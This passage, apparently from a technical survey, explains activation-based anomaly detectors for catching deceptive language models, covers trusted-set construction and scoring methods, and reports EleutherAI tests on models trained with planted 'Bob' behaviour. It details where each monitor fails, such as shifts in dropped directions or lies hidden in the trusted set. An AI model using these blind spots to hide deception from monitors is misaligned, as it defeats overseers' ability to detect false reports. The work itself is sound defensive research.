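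A harder problem is making sure that the trusted set contains no deception. A model that has secret aims but gives only honest answers in the trusted set can still be caught, at least in principle, when it starts to act on those aims. But if the trusted set includes small lies that nobody noticed, similar lies will count as normal and the detector won't flag them. Similarly, if the model considers in every trusted case whether honesty serves its aims, the activations that reflect this reasoning will count as normal, and the detector could catch the model only when the reasoning leads to a different decision.

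Xu asked how anyone could know that the trusted set was clean, and suggested starting from a model too weak to deceive. A randomly initialised network can't tamper with every sensor, so if the diamond appears to be safe, it is. Developers could then compare each later version of the model with an earlier one and check whether the diamond still appears safe for the same reason. Xu called this complicated and said he didn't quite know how it would work. The allowance ε is another reply, but it covers only rare deception. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports a detector that got only gradually worse with up to 5% contamination, but that tolerance doesn't help with a model that deceives throughout either.

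Honest and deceptive answers may also share most of their computation, in which case the decision to mislead would change the activations only slightly. This shared computation would not matter in ARC's formulation, where only the reasons for the value of *f* count, but an activation detector does not separate those reasons from the rest of the computation.

Xu proposed narrowing the target, for instance by monitoring how a system judges whether the diamond is safe and ignoring how it makes plans. Filan pointed out that someone would first have to find that part inside a trained network, which might be as hard as the original problem, and Xu agreed that this particular idea was not very plausible. A simpler option is for developers to compare similar outputs. If they compare an assistant's confirmations of finished tasks only with trusted confirmations, less of the variation comes from the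 subject matter, so a small change is more likely to stand out. Llama's activations differed between identically worded honest and dishonest denials, which gives some reason for hope. However, the researchers needed labelled questions to find that difference, and a general measure of distance might have missed it.

### Where trusted examples come from

Developers can start with cases that people can easily check. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), an early example from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced four datasets for studying systems that make results look good without achieving them. One turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and three measurements check the greatest shine of any item in the vault,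 the greatest hardness, and the printed contents. In one program, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has fixed the shine and printed-contents measurements at the values a diamond would give.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for actions, which never cause the measurements to show a missing diamond as present, and 76 hard ones. The 5,000 trusted programs use only easy templates. The 20,000 untrusted programs use both kinds, and in 10% of them every measurement shows a diamond that is no longer there. The task was to turn a model that predicts the measurements into a classifier for whether the diamond is really there, without any correct labels for the untrusted programs. Anyone building an anomaly detector also has a small set of data they understand and a larger set they don't, although Roger and colleagues were not scoring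 the distance between activations.

Easy cases tend to differ from hard ones in ways besides the one the detector is meant to catch. Another of the four datasets contains stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor. The trusted stories use very simple language. Many of the untrusted ones are more elaborate, and in some the AI does make the money, but by hacking or identity theft, which superficially resembles deceiving the auditor. A detector of unusual inputs would probably flag these stories along with the real deceptions. Johnston and colleagues built the same difficulty into their tests by using easy questions as trusted examples and hard ones as test cases.

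An earlier version of the model is another possible source of reference data. Roger and colleagues describe a system that first imitates human demonstrations and then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards good measured results. Before the second stage, people still understand what the system is doing and can rule out tampering. But activations from an earlier version are a poor reference for a later one, since training changes how a model represents things. Developers can instead record the current model's activations as it reads the earlier version's transcripts. These activations are comparable, but the current model didn't write the text, so they may not match the ones it produces when it answers honestly.

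Developers can also check the current model's transcripts against independent records. For the to-do list assistant, they could keep only the conversations in which the assistant correctly reported a successful function call, as verified against the log. These conversations most closely match the behaviour they want to monitor, and they are easy to collect wherever good logs exist. But if the set contains only successful calls, an honest report of a failed one will look anomalous, so the set should also include failures that the assistant admitted. Checking also shows only that a statement was true, not why the model made it. Keenan and colleagues say that their own method needs examples for which developers trust the mechanism as well as the output, and that these may be hard to get.

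### How broad to make the trusted set

A narrow set of trusted conversations is easier to check, but it leads the detector to flag harmless conversations because they are unfamiliar, as happened with the Swahili conversations described earlier. Adding more languages, subjects and kinds of task reduces these false alarms but also increases the spread of the trusted activations, so a deviation that would have been obvious among similar conversations may be missed among varied ones. A large set also takes longer to check and is more likely to contain deception that nobody has noticed.

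Xu argued for a large trusted set when new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. If a million trusted cases contain no deception, the model can't be deceiving much more often than once in a million cases, or an instance would probably have turned up. Developers could approve every mechanism that appears in the set and flag all others. Xu expected this to keep the false-positive rate to roughly one in a million.

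If harmless behaviour includes many rare mechanisms, even a large reference set may miss some of them. A standard way to estimate the share of new cases that will show an unseen mechanism is to divide the number of mechanisms that appear exactly once in the set by the number of cases in it. If 10,000 mechanisms appear exactly once among a million cases, about 1% of new cases will show a mechanism that the set doesn't contain. Developers can inspect new mechanisms and approve the harmless ones, but rare ones may keep appearing for a long time.

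The argument fails altogether if the inputs change, which Xu treats as a separate and harder problem. The detector then has to let through harmless new behaviour, because flagging everything unfamiliar would make the system unusable. For changes that developers make themselves, Xu suggests going gradually. If they add a sixth camera to the vault, they can use the first five to confirm that the diamond is safe, and then collect a new trusted set that includes all six. Similarly, when an assistant gets a new tool, developers could check its first uses of the tool against existing logs and add them to the trusted set before relying on the detector in those conversations. Retraining the model is a bigger change, because they would have to record all the trusted activations again.

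### Online and offline detection

Developers also have to decide whether to compare new cases only with the trusted set or with one another as well. An online detector scores each case alone against the trusted set. An offline detector also uses the whole batch of unlabelled test cases, without knowing which are anomalous. Johnston and colleagues liken the offline setting to gradual improvement, in which developers can accept some bad behaviour now and use it to catch more later. Online detection suits high-stakes uses, where developers need to catch the first instance of bad behaviour.

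Offline detection has more information because it can compare anomalies with each other: a single odd vector might be noise, but fifty that depart from the trusted set in the same direction suggest a common cause. Keenan and colleagues think this partly explains why their offline scores were better, and add that the gain depends on how much the anomalies share a mechanism. Johnston and colleagues found only a modest improvement, in tests where anomalous cases were not rare. If a model deceives once in a hundred thousand conversations, or in a different way each time, there may be no cluster to find. But a new group of users could easily produce a cluster, because their harmless conversations may all differ from the trusted set in the same way.

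A detector monitoring an agent that can delete files or send money has to work online, because a warning from the end-of-day batch would come too late. A developer auditing last month's customer conversations can wait for the full batch. Someone who needs both can use the online score to hold back risky actions and later compare the stored activations with one another to look for repeated patterns.

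## Computing an anomaly score from activations

To compute an anomaly score, developers first run the model on the trusted examples, record its activations at chosen layers and tokens, and fit a description of them, such as an average and a spread. For each new case, they record activations at the same places and measure how poorly these fit the description. They then combine the measurements from different tokens and layers into a single number. Each of these choices affects which deviations are easy to detect.

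### Choosing layers and tokens

Activations from the first few layers are usually a poor basis for an anomaly score. EleutherAI, which ran the Alice and Bob tests described earlier, plotted one model's activations on questions about city populations. At layer 1 the activations formed clear clusters, but these were unrelated to whether an answer was true or followed Bob's faulty rule. By layer 16, the direction in which the activations varied most separated Bob's cases from Alice's, and by layer 28 the clusters were further apart. On questions about sentiment, however, the plots showed no such separation at layer 16 and only a little at layer 28.

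Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, chose a layer somewhat past the middle of each model. They reasoned that features relevant to safety have emerged by that depth, but the activations have not yet narrowed towards choosing the next word. The best depth may differ between models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) locates the signs of a backdoor in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. Its method therefore monitors every layer, and it scores the change in the residual stream from one layer to the next to separate what each layer added from what earlier layers had written.

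Another option is to pick the layers that best reveal known bad behaviour. *TrajGuard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), selects eight layers using a separate set of jailbreaks. This makes sense for a known threat, but it would make a detector meant for unforeseen deception depend on examples of bad behaviour again. The layers that reveal one kind of deception also may not reveal another.

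The choice of token partly determines how early a detector can act. Activations at the last token of the prompt let a developer stop a suspicious reply before it begins, but they can't show a decision that the model makes halfway through. Chen and colleagues use the last token of the reply, which can draw on everything before it through attention. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes averaging the second-to-last layer over all tokens. For the to-do list assistant, a developer might record activations only at the tokens of the sentence that confirms the task. The trusted vectors have to come from the same positions as the vectors being scored, because a vector recorded at a full stop differs from one recorded at a noun even when nothing is wrong.

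### Mahalanobis distance

The standard score, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance from the trusted average described earlier, adjusted for the spread in each direction. To compute it, developers need the mean of the trusted vectors, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ. This matrix is a table containing the variance of each dimension and, for every pair of dimensions, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. The squared distance of a new vector *z* is

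*d*²(*z*) = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix Σ. Multiplying by this inverse is the multidimensional equivalent of dividing by the variance.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with a trusted mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.04, and no correlation. The formula then divides each squared coordinate by its variance:

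*d*²(3, 0) = 3²/4 + 0²/0.04 = 2.25

*d*²(0, 1) = 0²/4 + 1²/0.04 = 25

In ordinary distance, (3, 0) is three times as far from the mean as (0, 1). But the trusted data have a standard deviation of 2 in the first dimension and 0.2 in the second, so (3, 0) is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, while (0, 1) is 5. If the data follow a normal distribution, 99% of trusted cases have a squared distance below 9.21, measured in standard deviations. A detector with that threshold flags (0, 1), whose squared distance is 25, but not (3, 0), whose squared distance is 2.25. Real activations don't follow a normal distribution exactly, so developers have to calibrate the threshold on real text.

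The inverse matrix also accounts for correlation. Suppose instead that both dimensions have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, and neither has an unusual value in either dimension. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20, because the two values nearly always rise together in the trusted data but have opposite signs in the second point. Deception might break a correlation in a similar way. In honest confirmations, activity that represents a successful function call may nearly always accompany activity that leads the model to report success, whereas a false confirmation would have only the activity that leads to the report.

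A single mean and covariance can mislead when the trusted set contains several clusters. For example, if half the trusted cases lie around −5 on one dimension and half around 5, and each group has a variance of 1, the overall mean is 0. A new case at 0 then gets the lowest possible anomaly score, although no trusted case is near it. Developers can instead give each known group its own mean and score a new case by its distance to the nearest one, or fit a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as a combination of several normal distributions.

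### Too many dimensions for the data

With 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has more than 8 million separate entries to estimate. If the trusted set contains 500 examples, their vectors vary around the mean in at most 499 independent directions, and the measured variance in the other 3,597 is exactly zero. The matrix is then singular, meaning it has no inverse, because computing one would require dividing by those zeros. Having slightly more examples than dimensions isn't enough either, because some measured variances will be much too small by chance, and dividing by them turns ordinary noise into huge distances.

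One solution is shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance with a simple matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ′ = (1 − *a*) Σ + *a* *v* *I*

Here *v* is the average variance, *I* is the identity matrix and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. A simpler version adds a constant to each variance, but too large a constant can hide anomalies. In the two-dimensional example, adding 0.5 to the variances of 4 and 0.04 changes the squared distance of (3, 0) to 2.0 and that of (0, 1) to 1.85. The point (0, 1) now ranks below (3, 0), and the detector no longer scores it as unusual.

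Developers can also measure distance along only the principal components with the most variance. This leaves far fewer directions, so a modest trusted set is enough to describe them well. *TrajGuard* combines this approach with shrinkage. In the example, keeping only the first direction would give (0, 1) a score of zero.

A diagonal covariance matrix takes even less memory and computation because it keeps the variance of each dimension and leaves out all correlations, so 4,096 dimensions require only 4,096 variances. However, in the correlated example it would give (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same score of 2.

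The evidence conflicts on which directions are safe to drop. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined an image classifier that had to detect pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object. These pictures stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance and looked normal in the rest. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports the opposite for changes between a language model's layers, where the clearest anomalies appeared in dimensions that barely vary on clean inputs. The two studies measured different things in different models, and neither tested for the kind of deception that concerns safety researchers, so a developer who keeps only the top components risks discarding the directions that would reveal it.

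Keeping every direction can also make anomalies harder to detect, even with unlimited data. For normally distributed data in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction adds about 25. That was enough to trigger an alarm in two dimensions, but here it is smaller than the ordinary variation among harmless cases. The main difficulty with the claim that an anomaly detector responds to a shift in almost any direction is that the response is often too weak to matter.

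### Relative and length-normalised distances

Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance to reduce this noise. It requires trusted data sorted into groups, which for a language model might be coding, translation and reports of finished tasks. For each group *k*, developers compute

relative distance = *d*²ₖ(*z*) − *d*²₀(*z*)

where *d*²ₖ is the squared distance to the mean of group *k*, using a covariance matrix that all the groups share, and *d*²₀ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian (normal distribution) fitted to all the data without regard to group. The score is the smallest of these differences. In directions where the groups look alike, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel, which leaves the directions that distinguish one group from another. In a simulation with one informative dimension and many uninformative ones, AUROC rose from 0.831 to 1.0. In tests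 with BERT, an older language model, on requests of a kind it had no examples of, it rose from 0.755 to 0.920, but the advantage vanished once the researchers had trained BERT further on the familiar requests.

The subtraction also removes any anomaly that lies in a direction the groups share. If deception moves activations along a direction in which coding, translation and task reports all have the same average and spread, both distances rise equally and the score stays the same, however large the shift. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version of the subtraction on their quirky models but dropped it because it did worse than the plain distance. Developers with only one group need a broader set of background text, since otherwise the two distances are identical and the score is always zero.

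Another correction deals with the length of the vectors. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many image models the lengths vary far more than a normal distribution would predict. Long vectors tended to get high scores and short ones low scores, whether or not the picture was familiar. Very plain pictures, such as a solid black square, often produce short vectors and so escaped detection. Their remedy is to divide each vector by its length before fitting the mean and covariance, and again before scoring:

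*z*′ = *z* / ‖*z*‖

Dividing each activation vector by its length improved detection consistently across 44 image models, but the tests did not cover language models. The division keeps only the vector's direction, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), and an anomaly that changes only the length can no longer be detected.

Very low distances can also be suspicious. In thousands of dimensions, almost no trusted case lies close to the mean, because small deviations in so many directions add up. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a squared distance of 1,000 would be extremely unusual, but a detector that flags only high scores would rank that case as more normal than any previous one. Developers could add a lower threshold to catch these cases.

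### Nearest neighbours and local outlier factor

A detector can avoid assumptions about the overall shape of the data by comparing each new activation vector with its nearest trusted vectors. The simplest such score is the distance to the *k*-th nearest trusted vector. It handles separate clusters well, since a point in the empty space between them has no close neighbours. But it treats a given distance as equally anomalous everywhere, even though some kinds of trusted text vary much more than others.

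Local outlier factor adjusts for this by comparing how crowded the area around a new case is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. The distance from a case *p* to a neighbour *o* counts as at least the distance from *o* to its own *k*-th neighbour, which stops tiny gaps from dominating the result. The density at *p* is one divided by the average of these distances over its *k* nearest neighbours, and

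local outlier factor of *p* = average density at the neighbours of *p* / density at *p*

A score near 1 means that the case is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a high score means that it is more isolated than they are. Suppose routine confirmations lie about 0.1 apart and open-ended conversations about 1 apart. A new case that is 0.5 away from its nearest trusted confirmations scores about 5, but one that is 0.5 away from its nearest trusted conversations scores about 1.

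Both methods usually use Euclidean distance, so the directions with the most variance dominate, and a shift like the one at (0, 1) may go unnoticed unless the trusted examples are dense enough. They are rarely dense enough in thousands of dimensions, where the distances to near and far examples also become similar. Developers can rescale the directions first, but this brings back the problem of estimating a covariance matrix. A few unnoticed lies in the trusted set can also do more harm with these methods, because similar lies will then have close neighbours and get low anomaly scores.

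These methods also need access to the stored vectors, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses a compact summary. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* and propose a method for image models that falls between the two. They divide the trusted data into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in each cluster. An input's score is the number of its values outside these ranges, using the cluster that gives the lowest count. The method takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it gives a score of zero to a new combination of values if each is within its range.

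### Reconstruction and density models

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a vector into a short code and then tries to rebuild the vector from that code. If developers train one on trusted activations, it should learn the patterns they share and poorly rebuild activations that lack them. The score is the squared reconstruction error, ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖², where *ẑ* is the rebuilt vector. Some dimensions may be hard to rebuild even for normal cases, and the plain error gives these too much weight. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (2025) covers a competition to detect faulty machines from their sounds. Its baseline system therefore has a second mode that measures the error by Mahalanobis distance.

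An autoencoder can also rebuild some anomalies accurately. In the two-dimensional example, suppose it learns to keep the first coordinate and replace the second with zero. It then rebuilds (0, 1) as (0, 0), an error of 1, but rebuilds (100, 0) with no error, even though no trusted case is near that point. A larger code makes this problem worse because the network can learn to copy almost any input.

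A variational autoencoder partly corrects this. Its encoder produces a small probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training encourages these distributions to stay close to a standard normal distribution. The score adds a penalty for unusual codes:

score = expected reconstruction error + divergence of the code from the standard normal

A code for (100, 0) would lie far from zero and incur a large penalty. The score still misses an anomaly that has an ordinary code and that the decoder reconstructs well. This could happen if a deceptive reply and an honest one differ only in details that the network treats as noise.

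Normalising flows estimate how probable each vector is, without discarding anything. A flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation *g* from activations to a simple distribution *p*₀. Because the transformation can be run backwards, the probability density of the original vector follows exactly:

log *p*(*z*) = log *p*₀(*g*(*z*)) + log |det *J*(*z*)|

The last term, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives of *g*, corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around *z*. The score is −log *p*(*z*), so improbable vectors score high. A flow can represent curved or multi-part distributions that a single Gaussian cannot.

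The estimate may depend too much on which activations the flow was trained on. EleutherAI used flows that it had already trained on activations from the original Llama 3.1, before the additional training that created the quirky models. Scoring the transformed activations by the simple distribution generally worked poorly. Measuring Mahalanobis distance on the transformed activations instead, with the mean and covariance taken from the trusted set, gave almost the same results as on the raw activations. EleutherAI concluded that the extra training or the style of the prompts had moved normal activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. A flow trained on the trusted set would avoid that mismatch, but it has many more parameters than a covariance matrix and would need correspondingly more data.

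### Sparse-autoencoder scores

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a typical autoencoder turned 4,096 dimensions into 16,384 features, with about 100 active per case. Researchers can often interpret individual features, which might help them understand why the detector flagged a case.

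One simple score, which Johnston and colleagues tested, is the number of active features that were never active on the trusted set:

score = number of features *j* with *f*ⱼ(*z*) > 0 that no trusted example activated

If a new case activates 100 features and trusted examples have activated 88 of them, the score is 12. Computing it requires no covariance matrix, and developers get a list of 12 features to inspect. But the score doesn't reflect how strongly features are active or how they combine, so a deceptive reply that uses familiar features in an unfamiliar combination scores zero. The score also depends on the size of the trusted set. With few examples, many harmless features look new, while a very large and varied set may activate nearly every feature at least once.

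Johnston and colleagues also tried a diagonal Mahalanobis distance on the features, which takes into account how strongly each feature activates. Features that were never active on the trusted set have zero variance, so the method has to handle them separately.

Chen and colleagues' main method does almost the reverse of counting new features. They group the trusted examples into clusters and keep only the features that are active most often across the trusted set, sometimes as few as 25. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the new case and the centre of the nearest cluster on those features:

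score = Σ |*f*ⱼ(*z*) − *c*ⱼ| over the kept features

The method rests on the finding that similar inputs use similar features. In a typical cluster from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 22 directions accounted for 90% of the variation, so the detector has to describe far fewer dimensions than the raw data contains. Dropping rare features reduces noise, and on two of the larger models it considerably improved the detection of harmful content. However, it also discards the features that the counting method relies on. If a deceptive reply activated a rare feature for concealment and left the common ones unchanged, the count would rise but this score would not.

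These scores can use only what the sparse autoencoder represents. Johnston and colleagues' autoencoder, like EleutherAI's flows, came from the model before its quirky training, so it may have had no feature for the new behaviour. Developers can look for what is missing by scoring the difference between the original activations and their reconstruction from the features. A large difference means the features fail to describe the case, but it doesn't show why.

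### Combining tokens and layers

Averaging activations across tokens before scoring them can hide an anomaly. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts and two-dimensional activations. In normal texts, one token's activation is near (1, 1) and the other's is near (−1, −1). In anomalous texts, they are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that averages first can't tell them apart.

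If the detector scores each token first, it easily separates normal tokens from anomalous ones. With the example's noise, the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1 for a normal token and about 200 for an anomalous one. But token scores miss a text whose two tokens both lie near (1, 1), because each token is normal on its own and the text is unusual only in lacking the second kind of token. Averaging first would catch this text, since its average is near (1, 1), far from the usual (0, 0).

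Developers who score each token must choose between the mean and the maximum of the scores. The mean dilutes a short lie, as it does with a probe. If 5 tokens out of 200 each score 20 points above normal, the mean rises by half a point. The maximum preserves such a spike, along with any harmless ones, which are more numerous in longer replies. If one in 1,000 harmless tokens exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, the maximum flags 18% of harmless 200-token replies and 63% of harmless 1,000-token ones. The maximum can also miss a slight shift that affects every token. The mean would detect this shift in a long reply, because random variation between tokens largely cancels out.

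Hofmann and colleagues instead learn which tokens to emphasise. For each of several directions, their method uses attention-style weighting to favour tokens whose activations point that way, then compares the weighted average with the trusted set's weighted average for the same direction. With equal weights and enough directions, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens. In a news summarisation task, with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal inputs, it missed 4.7% of unusual inputs, compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens. The unusual inputs were texts from other sources, such as Reddit posts, so the result is little evidence of how well the method detects lies.

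Developers must also choose whether to score one layer or combine several. Scores from different layers have different scales, so before combining them, developers usually subtract each layer's average score on trusted data and divide by the spread. Averaging over layers helps when several carry a weak signal. In Johnston and colleagues' test on addition questions with a Mistral model, local outlier factor had an average AUROC of 0.855 on single layers and 0.999 when their scores were combined. When one layer is much better than the rest, including the others can lower the AUROC. On modular addition with Llama, Mahalanobis distance reached 1.0 at layer 10 but 0.964 across all layers. However, developers can't identify the best layer in advance without labelled anomalies.

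Taking the maximum over layers would keep a signal that appears in only one layer, but it would also create more chances for a false alarm. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* describes combining the standardised scores using a shrunken covariance matrix. Layers whose scores usually rise together then count for less, and an unusual pattern across layers can trigger an alarm even if no single layer's score does.

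### Offline scores

If a whole batch of unlabelled cases is available, developers can ask which cases the batch explains better than the trusted set does. Johnston and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the trusted activations and another to the batch, and compare the probability that each gives to a case. Written so that suspicious cases score high, the likelihood ratio is

score = log *p*(*z* | batch) − log *p*(*z* | trusted)

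In a one-dimensional example, trusted cases have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the cases in the batch are normal and half are anomalies centred on 4, so the batch has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5. A case at 4 scores 6.8 and a case at 0 scores −1.2. Directions in which the trusted set and the batch look the same cancel out, as they do in relative Mahalanobis distance.

The score separates anomalies from normal cases less well as anomalies become rarer. If only 1% of the batch is anomalous, the Gaussian fitted to the batch is almost the same as the one fitted to the trusted data, and the case at 4 scores just 1.2, against −0.1 for the case at 0. In thousands of dimensions, errors in estimating the two covariance matrices could easily hide a difference of that size. Johnston and colleagues had too few examples to avoid a singular matrix, so they kept only the directions in which the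 trusted data varied. This makes the calculation possible, but an anomaly that lies entirely in the discarded directions doesn't affect the score.

They also tried a Gaussian mixture that starts from these two distributions. It estimates the probability that each test case belongs to one or the other, refits both, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This can separate the anomalies from the normal cases in the batch more cleanly, as long as the second Gaussian fits the anomalies and not some harmless group.

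Quantum entropy, a score that researchers first developed to find poisoned training data, looks for directions in which the batch varies more than it should. Developers first rescale the batch so that trusted data would have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations, a step known as whitening:

*h* = Σ^(−1/2) (*z* − μ)

They then compute the covariance matrix of the whitened batch, *S*. If the batch resembles the trusted set, *S* is close to the identity matrix *I*. A group of similar anomalies stretches it in one direction. The score gives such directions extra weight:

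*Q* = exp( α (*S* − *I*) / (‖*S*‖ − 1) )

score = *h*ᵀ *Q* *h* / Tr(*Q*)

Here ‖*S*‖ is the whitened batch's largest variance in any direction, Tr(*Q*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*, and α sets how strongly the score favours directions of excess variance. At α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows without limit, only the direction with the most excess variance counts, and the score becomes the square of the case's projection onto that direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses this last version.

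Suppose the whitened batch has a variance of 5 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and α is 4. The first direction then gets a weight of about 54.6 and the second a weight of 1. Two cases at (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same squared Mahalanobis distance, 9, but their quantum entropy scores are 8.8 and 0.16. The score gives more weight to directions in which the batch as a whole varies unusually, which reduces the noise when there are thousands of uninformative directions.

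However, rare anomalies barely increase a batch's variance. If 1% of cases shift by 4 standard deviations in the same direction, they add about 0.16 to the variance in that direction, and if one case in 100,000 does, it adds 0.00016. Chance alone produces much larger differences. In a batch of 10,000 normal cases with 4,096 dimensions, the direction with the most variance will have a measured variance of about 2.7, even though the true variance is 1. The largest excess variance may also have a harmless cause. In EleutherAI's plots of the population questions, the second most important direction at layer 16 separated the easy trusted questions from the hard test questions that the model answered normally, probably because it tracked the size of the city. If Bob's faulty rule had affected the activations less, quantum entropy might have picked out the hard questions instead.

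### Data, cost and typical failures

The choice between these scores may matter less than their variety suggests. Across datasets and layers, Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse-autoencoder features. The methods tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The differences in data and cost are larger:

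| Method | Data needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, full covariance | Several times more trusted examples than dimensions, or shrinkage | One large matrix per layer; fast to score | A shift in one direction is lost among thousands; gaps between clusters look normal |
| Mahalanobis, top principal components | A modest trusted set | Low | Misses shifts in the dropped directions |
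| Mahalanobis, diagonal covariance | A modest trusted set | Very low | Misses unusual combinations of ordinary values |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Trusted examples sorted into groups, or a background set | One distance per group, plus one | Misses shifts in directions that the groups share |
| Mahalanobis++ | As for Mahalanobis | One extra division per vector | Misses changes in length alone |
| Nearest neighbours, local outlier factor | A dense trusted set | Must store and search the trusted vectors | Distances lose meaning in many dimensions; a few hidden lies make similar ones look normal |
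| Autoencoder, variational autoencoder | Enough trusted examples to train a network | Training; then low | Rebuilds some anomalies well |
| Normalising flow | A large trusted set | Expensive training; moderate scoring | Scores harmless changes as improbable when trained on another model or kind of text |
| Count of new sparse-autoencoder features | A sparse autoencoder and a broad trusted set | High if the autoencoder must be trained; then low | Misses new combinations of familiar features |
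| Distance on common sparse-autoencoder features | A sparse autoencoder and a trusted set large enough to cluster | As above | Misses activity in rare features |
| Likelihood ratio | A trusted set and a batch of test cases | Two covariance matrices; must refit for each batch | Weak when anomalies are rare; flags new harmless groups |
| Quantum entropy | A trusted set and a large batch of test cases | Whitening and a matrix decomposition for each batch | Follows the largest change in the batch, even if it is harmless |

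## Testing detectors on models with planted behaviour

To measure how well an anomaly score works, researchers need to know which cases are anomalous. Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI knew this because they had trained the quirky models described earlier to follow a faulty rule only when the prompt named Bob. Their detectors often separated normal from anomalous cases almost perfectly on arithmetic, but on other subjects the results were mixed for one model and close to chance for the other.

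### The quirky models

The questions came from twelve datasets. Five covered arithmetic, and the rest covered capital cities, hemispheres, city populations, authors, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference). A typical question asked whether a named character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The model had to give the true answer for an "Alice-like" name and follow a faulty rule for a "Bob-like" name. The faulty rule was the same throughout a dataset and sometimes gave the right answer.

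Johnston and colleagues trained copies of two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on these datasets, using 16 names of each kind. The models often learned first to answer correctly and only later to treat Bob's questions differently. On the capitals and authors datasets, neither model learned a clear difference before it started to overfit, which left ten datasets.

The detectors' trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, under four of her names. The test used the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind. Every harmless test case therefore differed from the trusted set in name, difficulty and content. A good detector had to ignore those differences and still flag answers that followed Bob's rule.

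The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets, after combining the scores from different layers. Attribution features, explained below, measure what the model's answer depends on.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on attribution features | 0.827 | 0.639 |
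| Local outlier factor on attribution features | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Supervised misconception probe | 0.642 | – |
| Quantum entropy on activations (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

More elaborate features did not help. Sparse-autoencoder features and normalising flows, which the researchers tried only on Llama, reached 0.737 at best. The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average of online detectors | Llama, average of online detectors | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy |
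|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | – | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Natural language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
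| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.637 | 0.386 |

For Llama, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.99 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.49 on the other five. No single task scored near the overall average of 0.741, so that average is a poor guide to how the detector would do on a new task.

### Behaviour that the model never learned

Some of Llama's low scores are little evidence about the detectors, because a detector can't find a faulty rule that the model isn't following. The researchers checked whether each model had learned its behaviour by asking it questions on which Alice and Bob should disagree, under both kinds of name. A model passed if it favoured Alice's answer for Alice and Bob's answer for Bob. In EleutherAI's measurements, Llama failed this check on hemisphere, natural language inference and science.

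Johnston and colleagues said they excluded such cases, but the Llama averages include all three. Without them, the average rises from 0.741 to 0.857 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.791 to 0.904 for quantum entropy.

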